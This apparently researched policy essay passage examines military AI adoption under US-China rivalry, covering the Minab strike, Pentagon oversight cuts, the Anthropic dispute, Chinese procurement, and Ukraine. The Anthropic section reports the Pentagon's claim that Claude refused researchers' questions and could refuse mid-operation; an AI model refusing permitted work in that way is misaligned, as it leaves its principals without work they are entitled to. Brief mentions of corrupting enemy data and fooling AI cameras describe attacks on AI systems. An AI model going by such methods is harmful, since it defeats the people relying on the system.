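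On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026); other reports put the total above 170. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but by 2017 walls separated it from the compound. One American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database.

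Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation told the newspaper about several other failures. The administration wanted an overwhelming first blow, which left less time to check targets. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff expected it to flag outdated intelligence, though it is not clear why. Hegseth had also made cuts of about 90 percent to the Pentagon units that work to prevent civilian deaths. The team at Central Command, which ran the campaign, went from ten people to one, and nobody from these units reviewed the school.

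It is unclear how much AI contributed to this. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. In March, American officials told *The New York Times* that human error was a likelier cause than new technology. Bad records have led to deadly strikes without AI. In 1999, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA relied partly on outdated maps. But reviewers are more likely to miss an old error when they have minutes instead of hours. Palantir has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind each target, and it has already caught some anomalies. Time did reduce the danger here, as premise 3 assumes, but only after the Minab strike.

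The link to rivalry is weaker. Competition with China may have led the United States to use Maven widely sooner, but the haste that the investigators described came from the plan for the opening strikes, and the United States chose the date of those strikes. Iran is a rival of the United States but not a great power. The harm also fell on Iranians, which gave the American government less reason to be careful.

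### Missed deadlines and empty posts

Outside the war, the Pentagon has moved more slowly than Hegseth ordered in his memo. He told seven "pace-setting" projects, including drone swarms and AI agents for planning battles, to give their first demonstrations within six months. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed this July deadline and has not said how the projects are doing.

Office software spread much faster. GenAI.mil, the department's platform for language models, grew from 80,000 daily users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, about half of its three million personnel. Much of this work is not very dangerous, since an error in a report might mislead a senator but won't make a missile hit the wrong target. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology official, said that AI could draft an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune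 (2026).

The Pentagon's oversight of AI has not kept pace with its ambitions for the technology. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on October 14 that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts as of February. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganization.

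ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that most of the ten parts of the Pentagon GAO surveyed had taken at least first steps toward oversight, and that the department accepted both of GAO's recommendations. The neglect also began before Hegseth arrived. A council meant to coordinate responsible AI stopped meeting in late 2024, under President Biden, and did not resume until August 2025. So part of the gap in oversight comes from ordinary bureaucratic neglect rather than a decision to take more risk.

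President Trump made assurance, meaning work to keep AI reliable and controllable, one of four pillars of a memorandum he signed in June. Kane and Chaudhry point out that he neither said which office would do this work nor directed any money to it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon had raised the number of companies whose advanced models could run on its most secret networks from one to eight, but the number of people to evaluate those models had not grown to match.

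Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, using autonomous drones as his main case. The table gives an example of each from his paper.

| Barrier | Example |
|---|---|
| Technology | The best object-recognition models perform about 30 percent worse on hardware small enough for a drone |
| Culture | The Army paired Apache helicopters with aging Shadow drones until 2025, though units had started leaving the drones at home |
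| Bureaucracy | A 2023 program called Replicator promised thousands of autonomous systems within two years and delivered hundreds |
| Politics | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone |
| Industry | One manufacturer says that building drones in America costs 100 times more, because weapons can't contain Chinese parts |
| Testing | An unmanned Navy helicopter first flew about a year after its contract but was not cleared for operations until 2019 |
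| Integration | A warship captain fighting the Houthis in 2024 put off installing an AI update he didn't trust |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited an hour for permission to fire |

Some of these barriers protect people, and the captain may well have been right to wait. Others, such as the decade the Army spent on the Shadow, mostly wasted money. Money alone does not remove these barriers, as adoption-capacity theory predicts.

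Replicator is the most useful example because American officials created it with China in mind. They had a deadline and bipartisan support but still fell far short of their goal. The Pentagon moved much faster when it copied a weapon that had already worked in war. A small company signed a contract in summer 2025 for a cheap attack drone reverse engineered from Iran's Shahed, and American forces were flying it in combat less than a year later.

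Rivalry has therefore sped up the adoption of software that helps people handle information, but it has mostly produced declarations about autonomous weapons. Rivalry has probably also added risk, because the Pentagon expanded its use of AI while cutting the staff who might catch mistakes. But the cuts to civilian-protection teams had little to do with beating a foreign competitor. Hegseth has complained about "overbearing rules of engagement," and he might have made those cuts even if China had no AI.

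### The Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon has also put pressure on its suppliers. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's memo required future AI contracts to permit "any lawful use." In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its limits, and on March 3 Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally gives to firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

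Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the time that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon replied that a commander can't depend on a tool whose maker decides which missions are acceptable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it told an appeals court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. It also argued that people might die if the model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. Anthropic was worried that unreliable AI would fire weapons when it shouldn't, while the Pentagon was worried that it wouldn't work when troops needed it.

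Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one in August as "unlawful retaliation." On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority held that the second law covers a supplier that might limit what the military can do, even if it means no harm, while the dissenting judge thought the law required malice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory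 send updates.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch. On November 20, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much wider restriction than the two Anthropic describes. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which quotes the interview, adds that the Pentagon used Claude in the Iran war even after its talks with the company collapsed.

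This resembles premise 1, except that the punishment came from a customer instead of a rival state. Other companies have presumably noticed that a cautious supplier lost its place and that competitors were ready to take it. OpenAI soon signed a deal that claimed similar limits but relied on contractual and technical safeguards instead of firm prohibitions.

But the punishment did not come close to ruining Anthropic. The company says it has lost billions of dollars in business, yet it raised $81.3 billion in November in the largest stock market listing on record, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Rivalry with China is also only one possible motive for the punishment. Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of the company. The appeals court majority disagreed and attributed the order to Anthropic's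 refusal of a contract term, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Even a government that was not in an arms race might want full control of its software during a war.

### What China is buying

China's government publishes nothing comparable to the GAO audit, so outsiders rely on official doctrine, purchasing records and military journals. Its 2019 defense white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. Georgetown University researchers have since studied thousands of public procurement requests from the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The Decoder reports that the requests covered unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defense, ship tracking, deepfake propaganda and systems for finding targets on land, at sea and in space.

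A request for proposals shows what an army wants to buy or test, but not what its units can use. US requests, for example, would have led observers to expect thousands of Replicator drones, more than the military received. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), an earlier Georgetown study, looked at contracts instead and estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, a serious investment but a small share of China's military budget.

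Chinese experts seem to worry about many of the same problems as American experts. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick, also at Georgetown, reviewed articles by Chinese defense specialists and found concerns about poor data, inadequate testing and systems that commanders could not trust. The PLA has not fought a large war since 1979, which leaves it with little combat data. Hegseth, by contrast, boasts in his memo of two decades of operational data "that no other military can replicate."

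China is also preparing to defeat American AI without matching it. Steckler cites reports that the PLA trains soldiers in "counter-AI warfare," which includes corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms. Training soldiers this way may be a safer response to a rival's lead than rushing an immature system into service.

This evidence does not show whether China accepts more risk than the United States. Chinese experts who write about unreliable systems may have no influence over the officers who buy them. American officials have less evidence about Chinese safety practices than about Chinese ambitions, which could lead them to assume the worst, as they did about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s.

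### Ukraine under attack

Testing and approving an unmanned system in Ukraine used to take between one and two years. The government, which is fighting for the country's survival, has cut this to as little as two weeks. One soldier told Steckler that troops at the front do not worry about fielding technology that fails: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

That attitude makes sense for cheap drones. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for about $300 that keeps a drone heading toward its target when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. By one estimate that Steckler cites, AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, though the strikes are still not very precise. When a module fails, Ukraine usually loses one inexpensive drone, so its government can adopt such systems quickly with little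 danger to its own side beyond some friendly fire and radio interference.

Even in Ukraine, the most autonomous systems have spread slowly. Every unmanned system still needs at least one human pilot, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. Humans outperform the available autonomous systems, so commanders have little reason to switch. The head of The Fourth Law said in January 2026 that reports of drone swarms were "overstated." The war has therefore not tested whether a desperate state would deploy a powerful but unsafe autonomous weapon.

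Ukrainian commanders at first resisted small racing-style drones, and later fiber-optic ones, because they seemed crude. They changed their minds after Russia gained an early advantage and frontline units demanded the new drones. U.S. Army leaders in peacetime faced no such demand and kept the Shadow drone for a decade. Steckler concludes that a total war against an equal opponent would lower most American barriers to military AI, but that these barriers remain significant in peacetime or a limited war.

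This is some of the best current support for premise 7, because it suggests that distant rivalry pushes states much less than an invasion does. But Ukraine also has cheap Chinese parts and factory workers who earn around $500 a month, which American drone makers lack, so the invasion may not explain the whole difference. Rushing weapons into use can also be dangerous in wartime. Steckler mentions the M-16 rifle, which the United States rushed to its troops in Vietnam and which often failed when marines needed it. An American war with China would involve far more dangerous machines than $300 guidance modules, and Steckler warns that the war might be over before the Pentagon had adapted.

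### Arms race or competition in adoption

Paul Scharre, who warned in 2019 about a rush to deploy unsafe systems, doesn't think the United States and China are in an AI arms race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he wrote that scholars usually reserve the term for rivals whose arms spending grows abnormally fast, and that AI accounted for a small part of military budgets. He also considered AI a general-purpose technology, more like the computer than the battleship, so countries compete to adopt it well and counting their "AI weapons" would make little sense.

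Much of what has happened since fits this description. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that every American regional and functional command now uses Maven, which has also spread to logistics and budgeting and replaced six to ten older systems. In May, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said his biggest fear was having too little computing power to meet demand from his own side, and "really not the adversary at this point."

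The spending evidence supports Scharre's argument less than it used to. Trump has asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for defense in fiscal 2027, up from roughly $1 trillion, and that growth would count as abnormal under most definitions. But the request covers everything from pay to submarines, and Congress may not approve it. Hegseth's use of the phrase "AI arms race" in his memo shows how he sees the competition, but it isn't evidence of how much either country is spending on it.

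For premise 4, whether competitors skip safety work matters more than whether their competition is called an arms race. In 2021 Scharre feared that, even without an arms race, each side would test too little because it expected the other to do the same. The cuts to the Pentagon's testing office fit that fear better than they fit his relatively calm account of budgets.

Scharre (2026) argued in June that the United States cannot expect the kind of long lead in drones or AI that it once had in stealth aircraft and precision weapons, because these technologies spread too easily to smaller states and armed groups. If he is right, decisiveness, as the race models define it, is probably low, since small leads will not last long enough to bring much advantage. A well-informed government would then gain little by deploying a system before testing it. But the Pentagon acts on its leaders' beliefs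 about decisiveness, and Hegseth's "speed wins" implies that he thinks it is high.

### Whether AI suits war

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, doubts that AI will work as well in war as in business. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, he argues that commercial AI depends on stable institutions. An online store can predict what its customers will buy because millions of them behave in similar ways, under laws and contracts that most of them accept. Wars start when such shared institutions have broken down, and the enemy tries to make the data misleading. In an earlier article, Lindsay and the economist Avi Goldfarb argued that better machine predictions would make human judgment more important, because someone still has to decide the military's goals.

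The Iran campaign shows that AI can be useful in war on a very large scale, but it doesn't refute Lindsay. American officers followed a set bureaucratic process to choose mostly fixed targets from years of surveillance, and conditions in war are rarely more stable than that. Minab was the kind of failure Lindsay would expect, because the database was out of date.

Jamming, smoke and decoys make it hard for software to work on Ukraine's front line, yet cheap guidance modules have spread there because they do one narrow task well. They keep a drone following an image for its last few hundred meters, which doesn't require interpreting the wider battlefield. Software still struggles with broader tasks, such as telling a working tank from a wrecked one or a soldier from a civilian. In one American exercise, marines got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and disguising themselves as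 trees.

Lindsay's argument is about whether AI works in war, while premise 4 is about whether governments will use it before it works. If he is right, the danger may be greater, because an army that expects AI to fail will wait for something better, but one that believes "speed wins" could deploy the same system and learn of its weaknesses in combat. Kane and Chaudhry also object that rushing evaluation to meet Hegseth's 30-day target could slow adoption, since operators tend to distrust models whose weaknesses nobody has identified.

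### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control," according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported. Neither government put that agreement in a written statement after the talks.

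An earlier promise was narrower, but it was written down. After President Biden met Xi in Lima in November 2024, both governments stated in their accounts of the meeting that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up much, since no leader wanted to hand over that decision anyway. Like the withdrawals of 1991, the promise came without inspections. Inspections would be harder this time, because inspectors can see whether a missile has been removed from its silo, but nobody can tell from outside whether an officer studied a target or just clicked "approve."

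The broader promise that Bessent described would also change little about current American practice. A Pentagon directive already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but does not define what is appropriate. The target at Minab went through several stages of human review. A rule that set a minimum time for each review, or required someone to check how old the intelligence was, would restrain both armies more, but it would also slow them down, and each would have to trust the other to obey it.

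The United States and China may benefit more from the channel they announced in September 2026 for telling each other about AI incidents. Neither country would have to give up weapons or accept inspectors. If one country's AI system misread the other's military exercise as an attack, officials could at least ask what had happened before they responded.
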